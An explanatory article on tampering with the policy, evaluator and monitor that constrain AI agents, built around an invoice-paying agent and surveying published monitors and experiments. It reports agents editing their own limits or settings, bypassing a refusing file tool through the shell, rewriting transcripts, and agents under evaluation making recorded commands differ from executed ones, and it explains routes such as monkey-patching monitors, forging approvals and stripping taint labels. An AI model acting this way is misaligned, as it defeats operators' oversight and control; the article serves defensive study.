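# Tampering with the policy, evaluator or monitor that constrains an AI agent

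## What an enforcement layer is and what makes it trustworthy

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, programs, networks or accounts. Because its output has real effects, organisations that deploy agents often put a check between the model and the tools. The check has three parts: a policy (the machine-readable rules), an evaluator (the program that applies the rules to a proposed action and returns a verdict) and a monitor (the program that intercepts the action and carries out the verdict). These parts and the data they rely on form the enforcement layer. Tampering is an unauthorised change to this layer. Most security claims about agents assume that nobody has tampered with it.

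Companies already offer such checks. Microsoft (2026) released a policy engine that intercepts each agent action before execution and, by the company's own figure, takes less than 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a comparable service. According to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway outside the agent's code evaluates every action that passes through it.

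### One payment, from request to verdict

A language model on its own only writes text. The harness is the program that turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes it as a loop that prompts the model, interprets its reply, performs any actions the reply requests, and reports the results to the model, repeating until the task is finished. A tool call is the structured part of the reply that names an action and its arguments. Joshi calls the reply "a request, not a decision", and the enforcement layer decides whether the harness should perform the requested action.

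Suppose a company's agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, compares them with orders and pays them through a payment tool. The current policy, version 12, lets the agent pay up to $500 by itself and requires a person in the finance department to approve anything above that. Version 11, now withdrawn, set the limit at $2,000.

An invoice for $4,800 arrives. The model writes a tool call with the supplier and the amount, the harness passes it on, and the monitor intercepts it before it reaches the bank. The monitor adds the other information the policy requires, in this case whether anyone has approved the payment, and sends everything to the evaluator. The evaluator reads version 12 of the policy, finds an amount above $500 and no approval on record, and returns the verdict "needs approval". The monitor then holds the payment and asks finance. If the approver agrees, the monitor releases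 the payment and the harness gives the model the bank's receipt. If the approver refuses, the monitor drops the payment and the model receives a refusal message. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for a monitor that holds effects until it can judge them, points out that an agent that is never told of a refusal will carry on as if the action had taken place.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the general pattern as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. When the agent proposes a tool call *t* in environment state *s*, the monitor suspends the call and computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), the state the call would produce. If the policy blocks *s′*, the state remains *s* and the agent gets feedback. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state.

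Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a similar working monitor, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). It collects facts about the action, the authenticated identity behind it and the earlier events that may have influenced it. The evaluator then derives what the rules entail from those facts. A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules yield neither, the operator's default applies. The median decision took under a millisecond on a customer-service benchmark, so speed is no great obstacle to checking every call.

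The company has reason to check at the tool call even if it gives the agent a limited login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the person who asked, the organisation that set the limits, the agent that chose the action and the service that executes it may all be different parties. A login shows that the agent may use the bank, but not that somebody with the authority to approve this payment wanted it.

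### The trusted computing base and the trust boundary

The trusted computing base is the set of all parts whose failure or alteration can break the security guarantee. "Trusted" means only that security depends on the part, whether or not the part is trustworthy. The trust boundary separates these parts from everything else.

For the invoice agent, the base contains the policy file, the evaluator, the monitor, the record of approvals, the supplier register with its account numbers, the bank credential store, and the underlying operating system. The model and every invoice it reads are outside the base. Joshi identifies six sources of material that enters a harness from outside the boundary: the model's output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work unattended.

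Whether the harness is part of the trusted base depends on the design. If the monitor is a function inside the harness, the base includes the whole harness and every library it loads, since any of that code could alter the function. If the monitor runs on another machine and only it holds the bank credentials, a corrupted harness can still request a bad payment but cannot make one.

Published systems draw the line in quite different places:

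- *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, counts only the kernel engine and the rules loaded before the agent starts. Its compiler and the program that launches the agent stay outside, and a bug there can weaken only the extra rules that the agent wrote for itself. A compromise of the kernel is out of scope.
- *Agenra* (2026) checks calls with a small core whose functions carry mathematical proofs. The code that translates policies, the code that carries messages to and from the core, and the compiler remain trusted without such proofs.
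- FORGE's base comprises the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks what influenced them, and the monitor.

Each of these designs assumes that the enforcement layer is protected from tampering. *Agenra* requires that the monitor and the path to the tools "must be protected from modification" and leaves that protection to whoever deploys it. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that authorises an action that could compromise the base, including a change to the policy itself. This is a legitimate way to state a theorem, but an operator who relies on it still has to make sure the assumption holds.

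The supplier register shows why the base should include data as well as code. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. In the invoice example, the same fault would send an approved payment to the wrong account even though every program in the layer was intact.

### Anderson's three requirements

The standard test for an enforcement mechanism dates from 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), shifted attention from outside intruders to malicious users who already have legitimate access and can write programs. One fear was that such a user would modify the operating system to suspend its controls, which is tampering in the sense used here.

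The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
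3. It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold, or that the check gives the right answers.

The last requirement, now usually called verifiability, is the basis for certifying a system as secure, because without it nobody can establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases. Trial attacks cannot establish this. Elsewhere in the report, Anderson discusses "tiger teams", groups that tested systems by trying to break into them. Every known team had succeeded, but even if one had failed, the system's security would have remained unknown.

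Anderson then checked a real system against the list, a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a simple form of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself were counted as the reference monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had repeatedly broken it in exercises, which showed that it could not protect itself.

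GCOS III met none of the three requirements. These are independent, though, so a monitor for the invoice agent can meet any two and fail the third.

A monitor can be tamper-proof and verifiable and still miss some actions. Suppose its evaluator is a hundred lines long, has passed every test, and sits with its policy on a locked-down server. If the agent also has a general-purpose tool for running programs, and one program on the machine can reach the bank directly, the agent can make payments that the monitor never checks. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the working directory, but its shell, which runs arbitrary commands, would do so. When a real model controlled the agent, it made the write through the shell in all five runs, in four of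 them after the file tool had refused. *Kairos* attributes the weakness to checking at the tool call, which covers only the actions that the agent declares, because a declared action such as "run this program" can have effects that the declaration does not list.

Suppose the second route is closed and the hundred-line check is kept, but the policy file is stored in a folder that the agent can write to. Every payment then goes through a well-tested check, but the agent can change the 500 limit that the check enforces. Li and colleagues tested for this too. With permission prompts switched off, each of the three agents could write to its own settings file in five runs out of five, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a stricter mode. The experiment showed that the files were writable, but it did not test whether the programs would adopt the changed settings.

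Finally, the monitor and policy can run on a separate server that every payment must pass through, with a second language model judging each payment against a policy written in English. Nobody can then alter or bypass them from the agent's side. However, there is no way to show in advance that the monitor will stop every payment above $500, whatever the invoice says about urgency or instalments. In their audit of agent defences, Li and colleagues give monitors of this kind only partial credit for verifiability because their correctness depends on a model.

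Some designers claim all three properties for their systems. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims them for its monitor, ARM, and explains its grounds unusually clearly. ARM is always invoked because, in the deployment the paper assumes, it is the only proxy between the model and the tool server. It is tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process and the agent cannot modify its rules. It is verifiable because its four layers of checks are deterministic and can each be tested alone. The first ground depends on how the operator has connected the system and could stop being true when somebody adds another tool. The second covers tampering by the agent but does not address what an administrator could do.

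As Anderson stated, the reference monitor is also limited by its assumptions that the system can identify its users, that communications and premises are secure, and that the hardware works. Version 12 depends especially on the first, since an approval means little if the monitor cannot identify who gave it.

### Tampering, bypass and a policy that is simply wrong

Suppose the company discovers that a supplier has received $4,800 that no person approved. Three quite different failures could have produced that result.

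In the first case, someone changed the limit in version 12 from 500 to 5,000 without authorization. The payment went through the monitor, and the evaluator applied the altered limit. This is tampering with the policy, but someone could equally have tampered with the evaluator or the monitor.

The second case is bypass. The policy, evaluator and monitor are still as the company installed them, but the payment reached the bank by a route that does not go through the monitor. Tampering and bypass can occur together, because once a tamperer has removed the monitor from the payment path, every later payment bypasses it.

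In the third case, the agent made twelve payments of $400 each. Version 12 of the policy limits single payments but not their total, so the evaluator correctly allowed all twelve. Nobody had altered anything or bypassed the monitor, but the policy itself was wrong. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems of agent authorisation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a documentation page for a policy language, contains a smaller example of a faulty policy. It requires refunds to be "limited to $500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below $500, so the rule doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500. By luck, this mistake makes the rule too strict rather than too lenient.

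The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Protecting the file from changes does nothing about the twelve payments, because the mistake is already in the file. *Agenra* and Palumbo and colleagues both accept that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement its policy omits. Even a perfectly drafted policy does not help if the agent can edit it.

### Who might tamper

Four parties could plausibly change the invoice agent's enforcement layer. They differ in what they can access and whether they intend harm.

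The agent itself may tamper with its limits in the course of its task. If it is told to clear all open invoices by Friday and the $500 limit stops it, editing the policy file is one way to finish, provided it has access to the file. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) addresses this threat, in which an agent widens its own limits while handling an ordinary request. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration, which gives them more opportunity to do this. The same paper reports an investigation in which agents under evaluation had shared ways to make recorded commands differ from those executed, affecting parts of about 7% of the examined transcripts. The paper does not present this small-scale interference with records as manipulation of an evaluator.

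An outsider can steer the agent without any access to the company's systems. The agent reads whatever suppliers send, and an invoice can contain text written to look like an instruction. If the agent follows it, the outsider can use whatever access the agent has. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* gives the example of a list of people allowed to message an agent. If the agent can edit that list, the message it is reading may persuade it to do so. The configuration tool in that system cannot distinguish a stranger's request from the owner's.

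A malicious dependency can attack the monitor or the harness from inside, because both load libraries and extensions written by other people. Joshi notes that an extension can name programs to run or allow tools, and his rule is that it may grant no rights until someone has decided to trust it. The rule cannot protect against a library inside the monitor's own process, which already has all the monitor's rights. Anderson's panel had the same concern about compilers, and asked for ones free of "trap doors", hidden ways to switch off the controls, or for independent checks of their output.

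The last party is an insider with write access, such as an administrator, a developer of the monitor or a contractor who maintains the server. Anderson concluded that everyone who designed or maintained such a system would need a clearance and "the highest reliability", a standard that few companies could apply to the people who look after their payment software. Tampering by an insider is also harder to distinguish from normal work than tampering by the other three parties, because someone at the company must be able to replace version 12 with version 13, and an unauthorised edit by that person uses the same account and permissions as an authorised one.

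## What fails when the policy, the evaluator or the monitor is changed

### A guarantee with conditions

The usual guarantee for an enforcement layer is that if every action reaches the monitor (*M*), the evaluator computes what the policy means (*E*), and the policy is the one the owner approved (*P*), then no forbidden action executes (*S*). In symbols, (*M* ∧ *E* ∧ *P*) → *S*.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that their monitor, FORGE, prevents any action that the policy denies from executing, provided that certain conditions hold. They require complete mediation, meaning that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, and faithful observation, meaning that the evaluator receives true facts about the action and its history. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user wants.

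Tampering makes one of the premises false. Editing the policy file falsifies *P*, changing the evaluator falsifies *E*, and removing the monitor from the path falsifies *M*. The conditional remains true and its proof valid, because the conditional covers only cases in which all its premises hold. But the proof no longer applies to the system, so *S* may be true or false. If no large invoice arrives that week, the company may make no forbidden payment even though it had no protection.

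One of the proofs in *Agenra* shows that the monitor's core never lets an agent exceed the quotas in its policy. In one experiment, the policy let an agent email a report once, and a search through every modelled sequence of up to eight events, about 12.3 million search nodes, found no forbidden delivery. The researchers then raised the quota to two and changed nothing else. The search now found a second email, which they confirmed by running the tools. The simulated reviewer approved every message, so only the quota had prevented a second one. The proof held in both cases because the agent stayed within its quota. The researchers were studying routine policy maintenance, but the core would enforce a quota set by a tamperer just as exactly.

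Only some changes to a policy make it looser. Of the 67 systematic policy variants generated in the same paper, seven let a forbidden action through, and two of them also broke legitimate work. Another 22 only broke legitimate work, 31 did not change the analysis's verdicts, and the remaining seven were not valid policies. Accidental damage to a policy is therefore quite likely to do nothing or to stop the agent from working, which somebody will notice. A tamperer, however, can choose one of the few edits that let a forbidden action through. The guarantee also covers only forbidden actions, so an edit that lowers the invoice agent's limit to zero would halt every unapproved payment without violating *S*.

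The finance director who signed off version 12 probably read a sentence in English, but the evaluator applies a file of rules. FORGE can produce such a file with a language model, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation carries no formal guarantee, since the model may omit a clause or add a rule that the text doesn't support. Before deployment, they therefore check that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule is justified by a requirement. If someone edited the file later, the evaluator's rules would be wrong even though the document the finance director approved was still correct.

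### One payment under four conditions

Suppose an unapproved invoice for $2,000 arrives. Version 12 lets the agent pay up to $500 by itself, so the payment should wait for finance. The table shows what happens when the layer is intact and when a tamperer has changed one part of it.

| State of the layer | Verdict | Effect | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Needs approval | The monitor holds the payment and asks finance | $2,000, needs approval, followed by the approver's answer |
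| Policy limit raised to $5,000 | Allow | The bank pays $2,000 | $2,000, allowed under version 12 |
| Evaluator always answers "allow" | Allow | The bank pays $2,000 | $2,000, allowed under version 12 |
| Harness no longer calls the monitor | None | The bank pays $2,000 | No entry |

Whether the limit or the evaluator was altered, the record shows a payment that was checked and allowed. An auditor with a separate copy of version 12 of the policy would see that $2,000 exceeds the limit, but not which part had changed. Running an untouched evaluator on the installed policy would show which. It would return "allow" if the limit had been raised to $5,000, and "needs approval" if the evaluator had been altered. An auditor with only the installed policy file would not detect a raised limit, because the file, the verdict and the payment would all agree.

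Reinstalling version 11 would have had the same effect on this invoice, since that version's limit was $2,000. The company had even approved that file at one time.

When the harness no longer calls the monitor, the log looks the same as it would on a day with nothing to flag. The payment shows up only in a record kept by someone else, in this case the bank statement.

The log can also mislead in the opposite direction if the agent framework ignores a refusal. Some frameworks consult the monitor through a callback, a function that runs before each tool call and raises an error to refuse it. *Agenra* warns that a framework violates mediation if it logs the error and runs the tool anyway. The log would then show "needs approval" for a payment the bank had already made, and an auditor would conclude that the control had worked.

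Commercial logs have the same limits. Microsoft's policy engine is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit's audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but does not verify that the action succeeded. The toolkit also links log entries in a Merkle chain, which uses cryptographic fingerprints to expose later changes to an entry. The chain does not help if the monitor accurately records a wrong verdict, or if the payment never reached the monitor.

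An agent's session transcript is often the only record of what it did, and that may not be intact either. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when permission prompts were off.

### Why code in the same process can replace the monitor

Monkey-patching means replacing a function or object of a running program from other code in the same process. This works in Python because a program normally looks up a function by name at the moment of the call. Other code in the process can attach a different function to that name, and later calls through the name will reach the replacement. This kind of tampering leaves the source file on disk unchanged, so comparing files would not reveal it.

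Programmers use this feature for good reasons, for example to simulate a bank in a test or to add logging to a library they did not write. Monitors rely on similar techniques. FORGE wraps the functions that three agent frameworks use to dispatch tool calls, and the request functions of two web libraries, so an operator can add it to an existing agent without rewriting the agent. However, the interpreter (the program that runs Python code) gives the wrapper no special status, so any other code running there can replace it.

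FORGE limits part of this danger by evaluating the policy in a separate service. The service itself verifies the identity behind each request, so the agent's runtime cannot forge that identity. This protects the verdict, but if other code replaced the wrapper, the service would never receive the request, as in the last row of the table.

Other languages have the same problem. An operating system gives each process its own memory and prevents other processes from writing to it, but all code inside a process shares the same memory, files and credentials. The operating system therefore doesn't protect a monitor from untrusted code running in the same process. Marking a function as private or giving it an obscure name prevents accidental changes, but not deliberate ones. A compiled language makes the monitor less convenient to replace, but native code in the process can still write to its memory.

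Both *Agenra* and Microsoft acknowledge this limit. In *Agenra*, an agent may propose tool calls, but only the application may change the policy, register values or issue approvals. The software separates these roles by Python object identity: it checks that a caller has supplied the same object the program created, not just one that looks like it. This is enough against a model that can only write tool calls, but *Agenra* states that it "does not isolate arbitrary Python code".

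Microsoft's *Architecture*, a documentation page for version 4.0.0 of the toolkit, states just as directly, "The enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter". In a post for developers, Microsoft presents this arrangement as an advantage because the check plugs into the agent framework and needs "no sidecars, no proxies", that is, no separate programs for the action to pass through. This does make the check fast and easy to install. For high-security deployments, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, with the enforcement software inside. The container separates the agent from the host machine and from other agents, which limits the damage a compromised agent can do elsewhere. But the monitor is in the container with the agent, so the container does not make it any harder to alter.

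How much this matters depends on what else runs in the process. If the invoice agent's only tools are for reading mail and making payments, the model cannot run code and so cannot patch anything. It could patch the harness if a tool ran model-written Python inside the harness's own interpreter. A malicious library is dangerous with or without such a tool.

Moving the code-running tool to another process closes the direct route to the monitor's memory, but it does not fully isolate the two processes. Li and colleagues found that under all three coding agents they tested, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. Programs often keep keys and passwords there, so an agent could obtain the credential the monitor is supposed to guard.

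### Intact code, altered inputs

An evaluator applies the policy to a set of facts, so a false fact can produce the wrong verdict even when every program and rule is as the owner approved it. The conditional therefore needs a fourth premise, *F*, that the facts are true. Palumbo and colleagues call this faithful observation.

Source labels are a clear example. In one FORGE scenario, an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction, then reads a sensitive internal file, and finally tries to email somebody outside the company. The policy has one rule for this:

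Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*), Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*).

The policy denies an action *a* if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Labels carry over from each event to whatever depends on it. The email inherits "untrusted" from the vendor's document and "sensitive" from the internal file, so the evaluator derives a denial. If someone removes the "untrusted" label from the vendor's document, the evaluator can no longer derive Tainted(*a*). Datalog, the language of the rules, treats anything it cannot derive as false. The evaluator therefore derives no denial, and because this policy allows whatever it does not forbid, the email goes out.

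Some of FORGE's best results come from this rule. With it, none of five attempts to extract secret data succeeded, while all five succeeded when the agent had only a written instruction not to leak data. But the tested policy used file paths to decide which documents were untrusted. Anyone who can change the list of untrusted paths can stop the rule from applying to a document without changing the rule itself.

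Missing facts can also make a policy stricter. Another FORGE rule denies a protected call unless an approval for it is on record, and version 12 does the same for payments above $500. If the approval record disappears, the payment is held. The danger with these rules is an invented record. If someone adds an entry saying that finance approved the $2,000 invoice, the evaluator correctly returns "allow", and the log will list the approval as the reason. An auditor would find this harder to detect than a raised limit, because version 12 permits an approved payment of $2,000.

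Li and colleagues found that Codex CLI, which can use a second model to review proposed actions, keeps the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write to. They did not test whether an agent could get a harmful action approved by changing the file. *Agenra* makes old approvals less useful by tying each one to a single call with exact arguments and using it up before the tool runs. *Agenra* would not stop a forged new approval, however, because its proof assumes that only a trusted party issues approvals.

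Tool schemas are easier to overlook. A schema describes a tool's arguments and, in some systems, its effects, and the monitor uses it to decide which rules apply. *Agenra* reports that the monitor let through an undeclared deletion after the researchers registered a tool for batch operations with fewer effects than it had. In the invoice example, someone could change the schema of the payment-scheduling tool so that the tool appears only to edit a calendar. The $500 limit would still be in the policy, but the evaluator would have no reason to apply it. Li and colleagues recommend a check whenever a tool's description changes.

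Some rules depend on the time. For example, an approval may expire after a day, or the agent may be allowed to pay only during office hours. A wrong clock can then make an expired approval pass as valid or allow a payment at midnight. Palumbo and colleagues note that limits on how often an agent may act also require bookkeeping with timestamps in their current policy language. The best available experiment tested the agent's own sense of time, not an evaluator's clock. When Li and colleagues put a false date in a note, it changed no action in 30 runs, because the agents checked the date by running a command. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time through a channel the model cannot override and that time-dependent rules be evaluated outside the model.

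Enforcing a rule that refers to earlier actions depends on stored state. If the company stops the run of $400 payments by adding a monthly cap, the evaluator needs a running total. Resetting that total to zero restores the full allowance without changing the cap in the policy. FORGE saves a graph of past events and their connections. According to Palumbo and colleagues, an extra connection in the graph can only make enforcement stricter, while a missing one can mean that the policy is applied without part of the history.

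Forged records in saved transcripts can also mislead coding agents. Li and colleagues added one to the transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the session resumed, each agent loaded it as a message from the user, in eight runs out of eight. The forgery required write access to the user's files, and the agents ignored records in the wrong format. A forged message could also mislead an evaluator. One of FORGE's test policies depends on whether the user requested an action, and a monitor that checked this against a forged transcript would find a request that the user never made.

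If the evaluator is itself a language model, the text that it judges can also influence its verdict.

### When there is no policy

An enforcement layer fails closed if it denies actions when it cannot reach a valid verdict, and fails open if it allows them. Several products fail closed, which is the cautious choice. Li and colleagues fed five kinds of failed reply, including malformed text and a dropped connection, to the model-based monitors of Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries.

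A missing policy, however, is not necessarily treated as an error. According to Microsoft's documentation, its toolkit denies an action if an error occurs during evaluation, but allows every action by default when no policies are loaded. An empty set of rules is a valid input, so the evaluator runs without error, finds no rule that allows or denies the action, and returns the default.

Microsoft describes how this can happen by accident. A developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, and the dashboard displays "governed" although the toolkit enforces no rules. Someone who removes the policy before the program starts could cause the same failure, provided the program treats the missing file as an empty policy rather than an error. The invoice agent could then pay any amount, and the log would list each payment as allowed. The *Architecture* page calls the toolkit's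 check "fail-closed" without mentioning this exception, so an operator who read only that page could easily be misled.

For production use, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies every action unless a rule permits it. The toolkit also has commands that report which policies are loaded and whether the defaults are permissive. Microsoft says it is working on a startup warning and a dashboard that shows whether enforcement is in effect.

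When a monitor denies by default, the loss of the whole policy is easy to notice, because the agent stops doing things like paying invoices and suppliers start to complain. Denying by default helps much less when only part of the policy disappears. *Agenra* denies any flow of data that no rule allows, yet when the researchers removed a rule restricting where the text of an email had to come from, the monitor let a forbidden email through, because the policy still contained the permission to send email.

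The same applies to version 12, where the effect of deleting a rule depends on how the rules are written. If a single rule permits payments up to $500, deleting that rule stops the agent from paying anything on its own. If one rule permits payments and another requires approval above $500, deleting the second rule lets the agent pay any amount, even in strict mode.

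## The case for assuming a trusted enforcement layer

Most designers of agent monitors assume that nobody has altered the enforcement layer, and they leave the operator to ensure this. The assumption has benefits, and some deployments can meet it without much effort.

### What a designer gains

The main benefit of assuming a trusted enforcement layer is that designers can make an exact claim about the evaluator. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box that may attempt any action, so their guarantee for FORGE does not depend on whether the model misunderstood its task or followed a planted instruction. They can give the agent this much freedom because everything on the other side of the trust boundary is fixed. Datalog evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts and yields a single result, so the same rules and facts always produce the same verdict. If the rules or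 the program could change, the designer would also have to model everyone who might change them and every way they might do it. Those differ from one company's servers to the next, so it is hard to see what general theorem anyone could prove.

The assumption also keeps the layer portable. FORGE's rules rely only on the declared meaning of the facts, so any system that supplies facts with that meaning can use them. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit is available for Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET, and attaches through the existing extension points of agent frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. A monitor that relied on one operating system's protections or one kind of processor would be harder to move.

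Finally, a check at the tool call can take into account what the action means. For the invoice agent, the monitor receives a supplier, an amount and an approval, while the operating system handles a program sending encrypted data to the bank. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that enforcement should reach down to the operating system, but it acknowledges that a tool's reply containing a planted instruction is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system). In a test from *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), every violation uses a tool that the policy permits. The call is wrong only because of its arguments, the resource or the context, as when a transfer exceeds its limit.

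*Agenra* makes especially full use of this information. In its main example, an agent must send the public summary of a private report to one recipient. The agent refers to stored results by handles, and the monitor looks up the values behind them, so the agent cannot submit the private report while claiming to send the summary. If the policy requires the text to come from the approved summarising step, identical text from another source fails the check. Recording what influenced each action also helps FORGE. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as conventional information-flow control and let the agent complete substantially more of its tasks.

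### Where the assumption is easy to meet

The invoice agent easily meets the assumption if its only tools read mail and make payments, and it has no shell, code execution or outside plug-ins. A hostile supplier can still make the model request any payment, but neither tool can write to the policy file or the monitor's memory, so the request must still pass an unaltered check. An administrator or a corrupted library could still change the layer, but the company already runs those risks with its payroll software.

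Giving the agent a shell removes two of the benefits, because it may let the agent reach the enforcement layer and it makes tool calls much less informative. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing monitors expect structured calls with known effects and explicit targets, which a shell command often does not provide.

Palumbo and colleagues' threat model excludes policies that permit changes to the policy itself or to process state, the memory and other working data of the running programs, which monkey-patching alters. An operator can use this exclusion as a test by checking whether any permitted action could have such an effect. With the two tools above, version 12 passes. It would fail, even unedited, if the company added a spreadsheet tool that runs model-written Python inside the harness.

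### Four threat models compared

*Agentao* and *AgentPolicyForge* make the same assumption as FORGE and *Agenra* in different settings. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that a host application can embed, with a permission check on every tool call. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang and colleagues train a language model to act as the evaluator.

| System | What an attacker may influence | What has to be intact | What the threat model leaves out |
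|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | The agents, outside content and anything derived from it, including one agent used against another | The code that intercepts actions, the tracking of dependencies, the monitor and a policy that expresses the user's intent | Policies that permit unsafe actions or changes to the policy or process state |
| *Agenra* | Documents, messages and tool results, and through them the agent's calls, their arguments and their order | The monitor, the path to the tools, the Python code around the core, the Lean compiler and runtime, and the declarations about tools and sources | Arbitrary Python code in the process, and requirements missing from the policy |
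| *Agentao* | Prompts, documents, tool responses, plug-ins, tool servers and other agents | The host application, the enforcement mechanism and the operating system's documented protections | A fully compromised host, kernel or user account, and attacks on model training |
| *AgentPolicyForge* | The user's request | The policy, the tool schema and the state shown to the evaluator | Changes to any of those inputs |

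All four account for an attacker who controls text the model reads, but not for one who can write to the policy. They differ mainly in how much else runs near the enforcement layer.

*Agentao* has the widest range of tools. It offers shell execution, plug-ins and sub-agents, and its sandbox for shell commands is optional. Whether its permission rules are safe from tampering therefore depends heavily on where the host application stores them and which files the agent's account can write to. Jin and colleagues assume that file permissions work as documented, but this does not protect the rules if those permissions let the agent write to them. The paper describes plug-in hooks that can make the check stricter by denying an action, requiring confirmation for it or adding restrictions. This sensible interface constrains a plug-in that uses the hooks as intended, but it would not contain hostile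 plug-in code running in the same process as the check. Jin and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee and aim to make an agent's permissions and actions easier to govern and inspect.

*AgentPolicyForge* shows that intact inputs do not guarantee enforcement. Its evaluator is Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model that Shang and colleagues trained over ten rounds on fresh examples of compliant and violating calls. They tested it with the policy, schema and state intact on 1,374 human-reviewed episodes, half of them attacks, and counted an attack as successful if at least one forbidden call ran before a block. The evaluator let 8.22% of attacks succeed in familiar kinds of scenario and 7.89% in unfamiliar ones. It also blocked 7.48% and 5.92% of the legitimate episodes, respectively.

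This worked better than giving the agent the policy and relying on it to comply. With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent broke it in 14.77% and 13.16% of the same attack episodes. Shang and colleagues also say that a complete executable check can be used directly where one exists. Their trained evaluator is for policies that a company has written in prose but never turned into code. For those policies, an operator who trusts the enforcement layer has a measured error rate but no formal proof that the policy will be enforced.

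### What the machine-checked proofs cover

*Agenra* and *Tether* use deterministic evaluators and support them with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small proof kernel checks every step of a proof. Both run the Lean definitions that the proofs are about. This removes a common weakness of formal verification, where the program that runs is written separately from the model that was proved correct and may differ from it.

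Many of *Agenra*'s proofs concern revisions to a policy, which can block legitimate tasks even when they only widen a permission. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the monitor checks the permission for B first. Someone then widens that permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the monitor counts the deletion against the widened permission, so a task that deletes A and then B, which the old policy allowed, now fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old policy forbade.

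*Agenra* looks for a simulation between the old and new permissions to rule out such losses. A simulation is a relation between the two sets of usage counters such that whenever the old permissions can cover a call, the new ones can too, and the counters remain related afterwards. Repeating this step shows that every sequence of calls, of any length, that was allowed before the revision is still allowed. The researchers tested the checks on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that the outside services return the same results under both policies. The proofs do not establish who made the revision or whether that person had the right to.

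Sending an email relies on code that the proofs don't cover. The agent refers to the text and the recipient by their handles. Python code translates the handles into identifiers that the Lean core uses and sends the request to the core as JSON. The core retrieves the stored values, checks their labels, origin and recipient, and deducts the call from the remaining quotas. Python then calls the mail tool and reports the result back to the core. The proofs cover only the core's functions. If someone changed the translation to map the private report's handle to the summary's identifier, the core would correctly approve the summary while the tool sent the report. The code that translates the policy matters just as much, because the core applies whatever rules it receives.

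*Tether* needs a larger trusted base because it is designed for agents that have a shell. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the system calls, and holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It then infers a sequence of abstract actions from these observations, such as copying a file or uploading it. If the policy permits the actions, *Tether* makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

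Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company inventory that must not leave the machine. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. *Tether* allows the first upload and denies the second, because it keeps a security label σ for every file. When the agent copies a source *s* to a destination *d*, the label of *d* changes as follows:

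σ(*d*) := σ(*s*) ⊔ *loc*(*d*)

Here *loc*(*d*) is the label attached to the destination's folder, and ⊔ combines two labels into the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. After the copy, the report's label is at least as strict as the inventory's. The policy permits uploading a file only if its label is no stricter than "public", so the second upload fails. The same rule works however many temporary files the agent uses.

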